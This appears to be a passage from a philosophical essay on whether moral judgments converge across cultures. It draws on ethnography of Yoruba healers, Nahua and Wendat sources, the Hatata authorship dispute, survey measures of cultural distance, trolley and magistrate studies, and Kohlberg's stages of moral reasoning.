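Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo interviewed *onisegun*, or traditional healers, in the Ekiti region of Nigeria between 1974 and 1984. The *onisegun* treated illness and advised people about business, family quarrels and religion. They belonged to a professional society with its own rules and a pledge of secrecy, and they asked Hallen and Sodipo not to name them. Hallen and Sodipo combined the healers' answers because they wanted to learn how Yoruba speakers use certain words. This was a sensible way to study a language, but it means we can't tell whether any one healer disagreed with the others about how to live.

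Their main finding was that the *onisegun* used the Yoruba word translators render as "know" only for what a person has witnessed, and treated everything else as belief that needed careful testimony to support it. English speakers say they know many things that they have only read or heard. Suppose a village hears that a man has beaten his wife, and a healer won't condemn him before hearing from someone who saw it. An English visitor who says that everyone knows he did it might wrongly conclude that the healer thinks wife-beating is acceptable. Ideal conditions require full factual knowledge, and people who disagree about what counts as knowing may also disagree about when those conditions are met.

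Hallen thinks anthropologists have often made errors of this kind. They translated what people told them, found it seemed contradictory, and decided the speakers were irrational, although the translation may have been wrong. To avoid this, the American philosopher Donald Davidson recommended assuming that the speakers agree with us about most things. He argued that we can't translate a foreign language at all without this assumption. If our translation implies that they have wildly false beliefs about trees, the word we translated as "tree" probably means something else.

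Davidson and others applied this argument to moral words and concluded that cultures can't disagree very much about morality. But a translator who follows Davidson's advice will tend to find agreement whether or not it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) uses courage as an example. If "courage" means facing difficulty to achieve something good, nearly every society values it, but a warrior and a pacifist who both praise courage would recommend very different conduct. The choice of word affects how much disagreement we see, as it did in the translations of Mozi. An interviewer therefore has to ask about particular cases, as Brandt did with the birds.

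### Nahua elders and a Franciscan friar

Spain conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, so later researchers could not interview thinkers whom Europeans had not influenced. The fullest account of ethical thought among the Nahua, the people of central Mexico who included the Aztecs, comes from a Franciscan missionary, Bernardino de Sahagún. In the 1540s he began collecting the formal speeches that Nahua elders made to rulers, newlyweds and children. He later questioned groups of elders who had grown up before the conquest. They answered partly with paintings, and young Nahua men who had studied Latin at a Franciscan college wrote down the explanations in Nahuatl. The result, now called the *Florentine Codex*, fills twelve books.

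In one Nahua speech, a noblewoman tells her daughter that people on earth travel along a mountain ridge with an abyss on either side, and must keep to the middle. Readers have compared this with Aristotle's view that virtue lies between two extremes. Both the Nahua speeches and Aristotle recommend moderation in food, dress and speech. But Aristotle thought a virtuous person could usually expect to flourish, while the speeches describe the earth as a slippery place where even careful people fall and happiness never lasts. The philosopher Sebastian Purcell, who has done much to develop the comparison, argues that the Nahua aimed at a well-rooted life instead of a happy one. If he is right, the Nahua and Aristotle gave similar advice for partly different reasons.

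Sahagún's motives could have biased the record in either direction. He compared missionaries to doctors, who have to understand a disease before they can cure it, so he asked a great deal about gods and sacrifices. But he also admired the speeches, and wrote that this mother's advice and a similar speech by a father would do young people more good from the pulpit than many sermons. Advice that resembled Christian morality was therefore likely to survive and be translated sympathetically. His assistants were Christians too. The elders he interviewed came mostly from the nobility, and we don't have the moral views of the captives whom Nahua priests sacrificed.

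Human sacrifice may not reflect a fundamental moral difference between the Nahua and modern readers, though it looks like the clearest one. Nahua priests taught that the gods had sacrificed themselves to set the sun moving, and that people owed them a debt. Someone who stopped believing this would lose the main religious reason for the killing. The *Florentine Codex* doesn't show whether they would also come to value a captive's life as highly as their own children's.

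Some colonial authors claimed that Nezahualcoyotl, the Nahua ruler of Texcoco until 1472, opposed sacrifice, doubted the usual gods and worshipped a single unseen creator. This would be remarkable evidence of independent agreement with Christianity if it were true, but much of the story comes from Texcoco's colonial historians, including his descendant Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, who had good reason to give their ancestors opinions Christians would respect. Jongsoo Lee argues in *The Allure of Nezahualcoyotl* (2008) that the real king worshipped many gods and supported sacrifice like other rulers of his time.

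### Kandiaronk and the baron

Kandiaronk was a leader of the Wendat, whom the French called Hurons. He helped negotiate a peace between the French and dozens of Indigenous nations before he died in Montreal in 1701. Two years later the baron de Lahontan, a French officer who had known him in Canada, published dialogues between himself and a Wendat called Adario. Most scholars agree that Lahontan based Adario at least loosely on Kandiaronk.

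Adario wins most of the arguments. He says that the French need judges and prisons because they care so much about money, and that people who behave well only because they fear punishment are not good. He can't see why anyone should respect a man for owning more than his neighbours. He also doubts that a just God would have waited so long to tell the Wendat how to be saved.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that Adario's views are largely Kandiaronk's own. They point out that other Frenchmen who met Kandiaronk, including some who had no wish to criticise France, described him as a brilliant debater. They also argue that Indigenous criticism of this kind helped start the European debate about equality. The historian David A. Bell replied that the evidence for this is weak, because European authors had long invented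 wise foreigners to mock their own societies. Lahontan also had his own reasons to dislike French law, since he had lost his family's estate to creditors and had fled the army after quarrelling with a governor.

Evidence from people with different motives is more helpful. Gabriel Sagard, a friar who lived among the Wendat in the 1620s, reported that they made sure nobody in their villages had to beg. When they heard that France had many beggars, they blamed the French for a lack of charity. Sagard had no obvious reason to invent a criticism of his own country, although missionaries sometimes praised unbelievers to shame Christians. His report makes it more likely that some of Adario's opinions were really Wendat ones, but it can't show that Kandiaronk made any particular argument.

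Neither side of the dispute offers much evidence that modern readers and Kandiaronk reached the same views independently. If Lahontan invented Adario's arguments, readers who admire them are agreeing with a European. If Graeber and Wengrow are right, Europeans learned some of these views from the Wendat, so the agreement is not independent. In that case, though, the dialogues would show that Wendat arguments could persuade people who had grown up under a king and an established church, which is modest evidence for convergence.

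### Is Zera Yacob's *Hatata* authentic?

Ethiopia has had written Christian literature for well over a thousand years, so its thinkers don't belong to an oral tradition. But the most famous work of Ethiopian moral philosophy also reached European readers through a missionary, and scholars still disagree about who wrote it.

The *Hatata*, or "inquiry", presents itself as the work of Zera Yacob, a scholar born near Aksum in 1599. He says he hid in a cave for two years while the emperor, a convert to Catholicism, was persecuting opponents. There he decided to use his own reason to test what Christians, Muslims and Jews had taught him. He concluded that God made all people equal, so no true religion could permit buying and selling them. He rejected the belief that menstruation makes women impure, and thought monks were wrong to despise marriage. When he married a servant named Hirut, he told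 her master that she would be his wife and equal, and no longer a servant.

If Zera Yacob wrote the *Hatata* in the 1660s, he was closer to modern opinion on slavery and women than Kant was more than a century later. But the first known copies came from Giusto da Urbino, an Italian missionary who sent them to a collector in the 1850s. In 1920 the Italian scholar Carlo Conti Rossini argued that da Urbino had written the work himself, citing the testimony of an Ethiopian convert and similarities to da Urbino's opinions. Claude Sumner, a Canadian who taught philosophy in Addis Ababa, defended the *Hatata* in the 1970s, partly by comparing its style and ideas with those of a companion work by Zera Yacob's pupil. The historian Anaïs Wion has since argued again that the work was forged, while Getatchew Haile, a leading expert on Ethiopian manuscripts, changed his mind and came to think the original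 was Ethiopian.

The doubt matters because a European forger would be especially likely to agree with later Europeans. In the earlier numerical example, agreement from an independent tradition raised the probability of universal convergence from 39% to 67%. Suppose instead that the witness has only a 50% chance of being genuine, and that a forger would agree with modern readers 80% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. The same agreement then raises that probability only to about 47%. It also lowers the chance that the witness is genuine from 50% to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a distant thinker who sounds surprisingly modern needs extra checking.

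Even if the *Hatata* is genuine, it does not come from an independent tradition. Zera Yacob constantly quotes the Psalms and says he had studied how Ethiopian and Catholic teachers interpreted scripture. Ethiopian scholars also read collections of sayings by Greek philosophers, which had reached them through Arabic. Zera Yacob and later European critics of slavery would have shared some of their reading, as Ibn Rushd and Mill did.

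## How ordinary moral judgments vary across cultures

The most distant moral thinkers left few records, and missionaries and translators shaped many of those. Ordinary people are easier to study because researchers can ask thousands of them the same questions in dozens of countries. Most of these people haven't thought about the questions for long, so their answers show where people from different cultures would start reflecting.

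### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, developed a numerical measure of cultural distance. They used the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of people about subjects such as family, religion, work and politics. Their data came from 170,247 people surveyed between 2005 and 2014 in 80 countries, which hold about 85% of the world's population. The researchers excluded questions about age and sex, and questions that make sense in only one region, such as those about trust in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

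The formula comes from population genetics, where it measures how much two populations' genes differ. For a single question, it compares two chances. Let *T* be the chance that two people picked at random from both countries combined give different answers, and let *S* be the chance that two people picked from the same country do. The distance is then:

(*T* − *S*) / *T*

Suppose two countries are equally large, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other think divorce is acceptable. Two people chosen at random from the combined population will disagree 50% of the time, and two from the same country 48% of the time. The distance between the countries is the difference between these rates divided by the first, which is 0.04. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.36. It is 0 if the shares are equal, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. Muthukrishna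 and colleagues calculated the distance for each question and averaged the results.

| Country | Distance from the United States | A split on one yes-or-no question that gives the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 58% against 42% |
| Japan | 0.115 | 67% against 33% |
| China | 0.150 | 69% against 31% |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 74% against 26% |

Egypt is the furthest from the United States of any country in the study. Even so, the measured distances are small, because people in the same country disagree so often. If 69% of Americans and 31% of Chinese people gave the same answer to a question, two randomly chosen Americans would disagree about 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen American and Chinese person about 57% of the time.

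Because the distance is an average across questions, a value of 0.15 could come from moderate differences on every question, or from complete opposition on 15 questions in 100 and perfect agreement on the rest. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted "very important" and "rather important" as the same answer, because people in some countries tend to choose stronger words whatever the question. This was sensible, but the measure therefore misses real differences in how strongly people hold a view.

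Two countries can also be about equally far from the United States but much farther from each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but the distance between them is 0.261. A country's distance from the United States therefore doesn't show how far it is from other countries. Universal convergence would require Swedes and Colombians to reach the same views as each other, as well as Americans.

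Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, checked the distances from the United States and China with a different method, training computer models to guess people's countries from their survey answers. The results matched the earlier ones.

Neither method can measure the cultural distance between a reader today and Aristotle's Athens or Gregory of Nyssa's Cappadocia, because both need answers from many individuals and the World Values Survey began only in 1981. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculates the distances with newer data, but has the same limit. A historian could guess what Athenians would have answered, but would have to rely mainly on what a few educated men wrote. So when someone says that past philosophers' societies differed significantly from their own, we can't compare that difference with the one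 between, say, the United States and Egypt today.

Researchers can apply the formula to any living group they can survey. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a study of four herding groups in Kenya, in which Handley and Mathew found that groups further apart on this measure cooperated less with each other. But national surveys include few people from small societies like the Hopi. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect the measured distances to grow as researchers learn more about Africa, the Middle East and the South Pacific.

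### Seven values in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used ethnographies to find out what people in different societies agree about. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

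The study covered 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies, chosen by other researchers to represent every region of the world and to reduce Galton's problem, which is that societies with shared ancestry or contact aren't independent cases. These paragraphs yielded 962 observations of people treating one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961, people treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs reported that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

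This is good evidence against John Locke's claim that almost every moral rule has been condemned by some whole society. The people who classified the paragraphs often disagreed at first about whether a value, especially fairness, was present, but never about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval.

The study by Curry and colleagues is weaker evidence that people in the 60 societies held the same moral views. They counted a value as present in a society if a single paragraph mentioned it approvingly, and a phrase such as "family loyalty" was enough. This doesn't tell us how many people held the value, how much they would give up for it, or whom they thought it protected. They found an average of 4.4 of the seven values in each society, but a missing value doesn't mean that people lacked it, since the anthropologist may have been writing about something else.

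Their categories were also broad. Reciprocity included returning favours, taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises. A society that requires a man to kill his brother's murderer and one that urges him to show mercy could therefore both count as valuing reciprocity. Helping relatives included taking their side in a dispute, so the father and son in Confucius's village who covered up for each other would count as sharing a value with almost everyone. But in the case of the stolen sheep, family loyalty conflicted with respect for property, and two societies that hold both values can still disagree about which matters more.

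The list also includes loyalty and deference, which some reflective people have criticized. Mill, for example, denied that wives should obey their husbands. Such criticism, like Singer's argument about the footbridge, may lead people away from judgments that most people share.

In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most of the societies. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original 60 were unusual, but counting words shows even less about what people thought a value required than a human reader could find.

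Breakey (2018), in *Same duties, different motives*, argues that moralities around the world share a core of avoiding harm, being honest, cooperating and helping people in need, although he allows that this core may sometimes have covered only a person's own group. Yet people give very different reasons for doing these things, including sympathy, honour, custom and the will of God. Breakey quotes Jacques Maritain's remark that the philosophers who advised on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed about the rights, provided that no one asked them why.

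Reflection is largely asking why, so it could undo some of this agreement. Someone who keeps promises out of honour may decide that promises to people without honour don't count, while someone who keeps them out of sympathy may decide that a promise doesn't matter if breaking it hurts nobody.

### When an accident is an excuse

Most Americans and Europeans think it matters whether someone meant to do harm. In 2016 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues published an experiment that tested whether people in ten societies, most of them small, judge this way. Participants judged a man who took a stranger's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looked like his own. They also judged a man who put insecticide into a well, either knowing it was poison or believing it was safe. In Los Angeles, people almost completely excused reasonable mistakes. In most of the other societies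 they did not, and in some they judged the man who poisoned the well by mistake about as harshly as if he had done it knowingly.

Curtin and colleagues found similar cases in ethnographies. Strict liability, under which a person faces the same penalty for causing harm whether or not they intended it, existed in 16 of the 38 societies for which they had information, usually for killings. They also found collective guilt, which makes a whole family or group answerable for what one member does, in 45 of 71 societies.

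People in every society in the experiment excused a man for hitting someone in self-defence. Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later cited this finding in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) to argue against dividing cultures into those that care about intentions and those that care only about outcomes. Overall differences in how much weight societies gave to intentions explained only a modest part of the variation in people's answers. Differences in how societies judged particular situations explained about twice as much.

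Barrett and Saxe also give examples of people who care about intentions in one situation but not in another. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people treat someone who accidentally kills a neighbour's chicken much more leniently than someone who does it on purpose. Americans also have strict liability, under which the owner of a wild animal has to pay for any injury it causes, however careful the owner was. In one experiment, American students assigned more liability for a truck hitting a cyclist if the driver was making the trip for a business.

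These examples show that it would be a mistake to rank cultures by how much they care about intentions, but not that people in different cultures agree. If people in Los Angeles excuse the man at the well and people elsewhere don't, they disagree about him even if they agree about self-defence. Barrett and Saxe accept that such differences exist, but their argument implies that the differences are narrower than a ranking would suggest. This matters for reflection because it gives people something to reason from. Someone who already excuses the accidental killing of a chicken can consider whether an accidental poisoning is different, and why.

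Some answers to that question would be about facts. People who depend on scarce water may think the man was reckless rather than unlucky, because nobody should put anything into a well without being certain it is safe. People in Madagascar who stopped believing that incest ruins harvests would lose a reason for ignoring what the couple knew. But Americans also tend to ignore what the couple knew, and few of them worry about harvests, so correcting factual beliefs might not be enough.

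### Wrongs committed long ago or far away

People in very different societies may also share habits of judgment that many philosophers would want them to give up. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults to rate seven serious wrongs, including wife-beating, rape and bribing a witness. They lived in California, a Ukrainian village and five small societies in South America, Indonesia and the Pacific. After rating each act, the participants rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society.

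In all seven societies, people judged acts less harshly when the acts happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and there were weaker signs of it in the other three. Asking people to rate the same act four times may have suggested to them that their answer should change. Some may also have excused people who grew up with different rules, which is a considered position and not just a lack of interest.

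If people really do care less about distant wrongs, cultures share this tendency before reflection. A philosopher who believes that cruelty is equally wrong everywhere would want reflection to remove the tendency. Others might decide on reflection to keep it, and we can't infer from the initial agreement whether more people in any of the seven societies would drop it or keep it.

### A runaway trolley in Nicaragua

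Philosophers often ask whether it is right to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In an online survey covering 42 countries, about 81% of people said they would pull a lever to send the trolley towards the one person, but only 51% said they would push a man off a bridge to stop it. People in every country were less willing to push the man than to pull the lever. Participants had to have a computer and be able to read a national language.

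Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, posed the problem in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who grow most of their own food. Because trolleys are unfamiliar there, they also described a cattle stampede that a man could divert by closing a gate or by pushing someone into a gap in a fence. About 94% of villagers said they would pull the lever or close the gate. Fewer said they would push someone, 78% in the trolley version and 62% in the cattle version. Almost all these figures are higher than those for any of the 42 countries.

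In another round, 120 villagers rated what someone else had done. Americans and Europeans usually think it is worse to cause a death by acting than by failing to act. The villagers did not make this distinction. When one person's death saved five others, they were as likely to approve of a man who called that person into the path of a truck as of a man who saw the person walking into its path and kept quiet.

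Many of the villagers explained their answers without being asked, and most of the explanations compared one death with five. Some mentioned consequences that philosophers seldom discuss. One said that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community. Another said that the Mayangna are few, and a third worried about the children the five would leave behind.

When 47 villagers answered this kind of question twice, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, and Winking and Koster could only guess why. If people's answers change this much within a short time, a difference of 20 percentage points between two societies may not tell us much about their values.

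People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Like followers of Kant, the Yali of Indonesian Papua hardly ever chose to sacrifice one person to save five, but the researchers who questioned them thought they mainly feared that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If so, the Yali were also thinking about consequences, and they disagreed with the Nicaraguan villagers mostly because they expected different ones. Someone who saw only the percentages could easily mistake this for a fundamental disagreement.

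### The magistrate and the mob

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some moral differences between cultures are probably fundamental. They were replying to realists who expect most moral disagreements to disappear in ideal conditions. Nobody can create those conditions, so Doris and Plakias looked for actual disagreements that ignorance, bias and bad reasoning don't seem to explain. If there are many of these, they argued, we should doubt that ideal conditions would remove them.

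Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes a well-known example from unpublished research by Kaiping Peng and others. In the example, someone has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish somebody at once, a mob will riot and kill many people. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. American students of European descent tended to say that this was wrong. Chinese students tended to say that it was right, and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

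The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain. The town was imaginary, so nobody had anything to gain. Doris and Plakias concluded that neither factual disagreement nor partiality could easily explain the difference.

They also used research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, which found that white Southern men in the United States were more likely than white Northerners to consider violence an extremely justified response to an insult. Critics answered that Southerners might just be readier to forgive violence, without thinking it right. If the disagreement is real, serious moral disputes can arise even between culturally close groups, since Muthukrishna and colleagues put the average cultural distance between regions of the United States at only 0.01.

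The magistrate case is less clear than it looks. Two students who agree that riots cause suffering may still disagree about whether the truth would come out and what would happen if it did. Fitzpatrick adds that both groups seem to have valued the man's freedom as well as peace in the town, since the Chinese students blamed the mob for what happened to him. They may have disagreed mainly about how to balance the two.

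Western philosophers also disagree about this. In 1957 H. J. McCloskey objected to utilitarianism with a similar story, about a sheriff who frames an innocent man. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, reluctantly accepted that framing the man would be right if it really had the best results. Both worked in Australia, so the disagreement can persist within one culture. The case is therefore better evidence that some disagreements are fundamental than that fundamental disagreements divide China from the West.

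Fitzpatrick's main objection is that the students had not reflected. He relies on a theory of how people learn moral rules that Chandra Sripada developed with Stephen Stich, one of Doris's collaborators. According to this theory, children absorb their community's rules without noticing, and as adults they apply them quickly and with feeling, often without being able to state them. People can also reason about morality slowly and deliberately, but seldom do. The students' answers were therefore probably starting points for reflective equilibrium rather than results of it. The same is true of the answers given by Brandt's Hopi informants and almost everyone else whose judgments researchers have compared.

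Stich thought that even wide reflective equilibrium mostly tidies up the judgments a person begins with, so he expected people from different cultures to end up with different moral views.

Fitzpatrick offers realists several replies. Coherent beliefs should support and explain one another as well as avoid contradiction, and few of the moralities people grow up with would meet this standard without major changes. Wide reflective equilibrium also brings in other theories, so a dispute about justice may turn out to depend on one about what a person is, which might be easier to settle. Finally, people could be expected to seek out experiences that might change their minds, such as novels about lives unlike their own or friendships with people who disagree with them.

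These replies describe how starting points could lose their influence, but Fitzpatrick doesn't claim they would. He thinks philosophers have described reflective equilibrium too vaguely for anyone to predict where it would lead. He admits that his objection also applies to evidence of agreement. If the students' quick answers are poor evidence against convergence, then the approval of bravery and family loyalty in 60 societies is poor evidence for it, because people may have absorbed those values just as unreflectively.

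Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, defends convergence more directly. He argues that the answers to the magistrate's case do show defects, including partiality, that ideal thinkers would not have. He also argues that people from different cultures would disagree even if realism were true, because individuals and groups are at different stages of moral development and use different models to think about morality. This could explain why they haven't converged yet. But Chinese students and Americans could each call the other group less developed, so the explanation needs a way to tell which group is less developed without assuming that its answers are wrong.

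### How much of the starting point survives

Stich and Fitzpatrick disagree about how much of a person's starting moral view survives reflection. Suppose two people start 10 units apart and each keeps a share *k* of their starting view. If the rest of their final view comes from considerations that move everyone to the same place, they will end up 10*k* units apart. That is 9 units if *k* is 0.9, as Stich's argument suggests, but only 1 if *k* is 0.1, as a hopeful realist might expect.

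Surveys and ethnographies measure the 10 but provide no evidence about *k*. Cultures that are far apart now could still agree completely later, and cultures that are close might not end up agreeing, since real people may also move in directions of their own, as the random walkers did.

*k* probably varies from one question to another. It may be low for judgments that depend on a mistaken belief about incest and harvests, and higher for a choice between an innocent man's freedom and a town's safety, where both sides understand what is at stake. Knowing people's starting points helps researchers choose which questions to test and find arguments that people on both sides could recognise as reasons. To estimate *k* for the magistrate's case, researchers would have to give Chinese and American students the best arguments on each side, give them time to think, and ask them again.

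## Tests of whether reflection leads to the same place in different cultures

To find out how much of a moral view survives reflection, researchers have to learn what people think after growing up, going to school, hearing arguments or talking a question through. None of these experiences creates ideal conditions for reflection, but each can show the direction in which people's views change. The largest body of such research began with the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who argued that moral reasoning develops through the same stages in every culture.

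### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg started in the 1950s by questioning 84 boys about a series of dilemmas (Snarey and Samuelson 2014, *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*). In the best-known one, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can raise only half the money, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should steal the drug.

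The interviewer cares more about the reasons for an answer than the answer itself. A scorer compares the reasons with descriptions of six stages, which Kohlberg grouped into three levels: preconventional (stages 1 and 2), conventional (3 and 4) and postconventional (5 and 6). The reasons in this table are invented examples.

| Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
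| 1 | Obedience and punishment | People will blame him if she dies. | He will go to prison. |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | She would do it for him. | The druggist has to make a living too. |
| 3 | Being a good person in others' eyes | A good husband would do it. | A decent man doesn't steal. |
| 4 | Law, duty and social order | He vowed to take care of her. | Society would collapse if everyone did this. |
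| 5 | Basic rights and a social contract | Her right to live outweighs a right to property. | People should change bad laws by agreed procedures. |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice | Any rational person would put a life first. | Other patients' lives matter as much as hers. |

People can reach either answer at any stage, so two cultures could go through all six stages and still disagree about Heinz. Kohlberg expected this to change at stage 6, where he thought people would imagine being each person in the story and give up any claim they couldn't defend from every position. The druggist would drop his claim to a profit once he imagined himself dying, but the wife could keep her claim to life after imagining herself as the druggist. If everyone who reached stage 6 reasoned like this, they might well agree. However, Kohlberg found so few examples of stage 6 reasoning that he eventually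 removed the stage from his scoring manual.

### Results from dozens of countries

In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. The first four of Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning appeared in almost every cultural group, and people generally moved through them in the same order. The postconventional level was much less common. *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* (Sachdeva, Singh and Medin, 2011) reports that it was absent from all eight tribal and village societies in the review. Snarey and Samuelson report that it appears to some degree in complex societies with well-developed schools, including India, Japan and Taiwan.

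Small samples could explain why one study found no postconventional reasoning, but probably not why eight did. If 5% of adults in every society reasoned postconventionally, a study of 12 villagers would have about a 54% chance of including none of them. The chance that eight such studies would all include none is less than 1%.

John Gibbs and his colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries in 2007. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), their results suggest that the preconventional and conventional levels are universal. But the studies used a questionnaire, which Gibbs had helped to design, in which people explain why it is important to keep promises or save lives. It scores only the first four stages, so the review couldn't show whether more people were reaching the postconventional level than in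 1985.

According to Edwards (1985), in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”*, Gibbs left out the last two stages because he thought they were reflections about morality and depended more on a person's education and culture than on growing up. If he was right, the evidence for a universal sequence is strongest for the stages that involve the least reflection. Children everywhere may learn to consider other people's feelings and then the needs of a group, but the question here is whether adults reach the same conclusions when they examine what they have learned.

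### Do villagers lack something, or does the scoring?

Kohlberg thought that people develop further in societies with more complex institutions. A villager who rarely deals with strangers, courts or rival political parties would need abstract principles less, but might adopt them in other circumstances. If so, the missing stages don't count against universal convergence, because the villagers haven't yet had the chance to reflect in the relevant way.

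Snarey argued instead that the scoring was biased. Kohlberg had developed his system mainly with city dwellers, and the official description of stage 5 called it "the 'official' morality of the American government and constitution". Interviewers in Israel first guessed that the collectivist arguments of people on a kibbutz, a communal settlement, belonged at stage 4, but after closer study they placed some of them at stage 5. In India, people appealed to the unity of all life, a principle missing from Kohlberg's system.

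Sachdeva and colleagues report that Buddhist monks in Ladakh, in northern India, scored lower than laypeople. This counts against treating the score as a measure of reflection, since monks spend far more time than most people studying how to live. The researchers who interviewed the monks blamed the scoring, which they thought could not capture Buddhist ideas about cooperation and nonviolence. Another explanation is that monastic life may discourage independent thought.

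Better scoring would not necessarily show that people in different cultures converge on the same moral views. Snarey and Samuelson conclude that people outside the West reach genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's scoring manual left out. A kibbutz member and an American lawyer could both reason at stage 5 and still hold different views, because one starts from the community and the other from individual rights.

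### Students and elders in Kenya

Carolyn Edwards's research in Kenya in 1972 and 1973 helps to separate the two explanations. *Societal Complexity and Moral Development* (Edwards, 1975) compared 52 students at the University of Nairobi with 36 community leaders, whose neighbours valued their advice. Along with versions of Kohlberg's stories, Edwards used a new one about a man called Daniel, whose brother had paid for his schooling. After an accident the brother can't work, and Daniel's parents tell him to pay for the brother's son to go to school. Daniel has a son of the same age and can't afford to educate both boys.

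About 31% of the university students used at least some stage 4 reasoning, compared with 11% of the leaders. The leaders' median age was 48 and the students' was 22, so if experience with moral problems raised scores, the leaders should have scored at least as high. Schooling is a better explanation, because three of the four leaders who used stage 4 reasoning had studied in England and the fourth was a primary school teacher.

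This fits Kohlberg's explanation, because schools may give people the skills to think beyond their own village. It also fits the idea that schools teach students to give the kinds of reasons Western examiners like. Either way, we can't tell from the students' answers where reflection would have led them without European influence. Even the proverbs people quoted in reply to Daniel's story may not have been local. A Meru man said his people had a saying that you should take the speck out of your own eye before removing one from somebody else's, which closely resembles a line in the Gospel of Matthew.

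Edwards suggested that stages 3 and 4 suit different kinds of society. When one Kipsigis man killed another, custom required his clan to pay the victim's clan, and mediators tried to restore peace between families who would go on living near each other. Stage 3 reasoning, which emphasizes forgiveness and good relationships, fits this task well. A city of strangers needs police, courts and fixed laws, and stage 4 reasoning helps people understand why. An elder who started talking about paying a debt to society would score higher, but this would not mean he had become wiser.

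If Edwards is right, villagers and city dwellers might agree about what each place needs, and their different scores would not reflect a fundamental disagreement.

*Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* (Harkness, Edwards and Super, 1981) compared two groups of Kipsigis men in one village. Neighbours considered six of the men morally outstanding and often asked them to settle disputes. The other six were of similar age, education and wealth. The leaders scored slightly higher for moral reasoning. Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker found a similar pattern among 22 men in Papua New Guinea, and Edwards remarks that the leaders in the two places sounded like each other. The two communities had very different traditions, so this is some of the better evidence that thoughtful people in distant cultures come to reason in similar ways.

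But the Kipsigis leaders did not agree with each other about what was right any more than the other men did. In one story, a father promises to let his son spend his earnings on a record player, then asks for the money to repair his own radio. Edwards prints all twelve men's answers to the question of whether it was bad for the father to break his promise. Four of the six men who were not leaders plainly said that it was. The leaders gave longer and more careful answers, and about half of them defended the father. One leader thought the request would show whether the son's heart was straight, while another said that a father had no right to make unfair demands on a son who was saving his money. Twelve men are too few to show that reflection drives people apart, but their answers show that people can reason better without agreeing more.

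Edwards still thought that competent judges from different traditions might agree on a limited range of acceptable moral systems, if not on a single one. She expected that no argument would remove all the differences in how cultures rank their values. Agreement on such a range would nevertheless rule out many of the moral views that people have held.

### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Kohlberg's dilemmas are mostly about rights, promises and punishment, so they may miss other issues people consider moral. In *Culture and moral development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller asked about a wider range of acts. They questioned adults and children aged five to thirteen in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian families included Brahmans and "Untouchables".

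People in both Chicago and Bhubaneswar thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog, or for a father to break a promise to give his son a pen for doing well in an exam. People in Chicago condemned a man for beating his wife after she had twice gone to the cinema without telling him, and a son for taking most of an inheritance and leaving his sister little. Many people in Bhubaneswar accepted both acts. They condemned a grown son for calling his father by his first name and a widow for eating fish, acts that most of the Americans considered harmless.

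The disagreement about the widow might rest on different factual beliefs. According to a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, giving up certain foods was a sign of loyalty to a dead husband. Some of those who condemned the widow also believed that fish would arouse her desires and that her conduct would offend her husband's spirit. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues argued that such people were applying a familiar rule against harming others, and differed from Americans mainly in what they believed about the dead. If so, this disagreement could disappear in ideal conditions. The disagreement about the sister's small inheritance is harder to explain this way, because everyone could see what she had lost.

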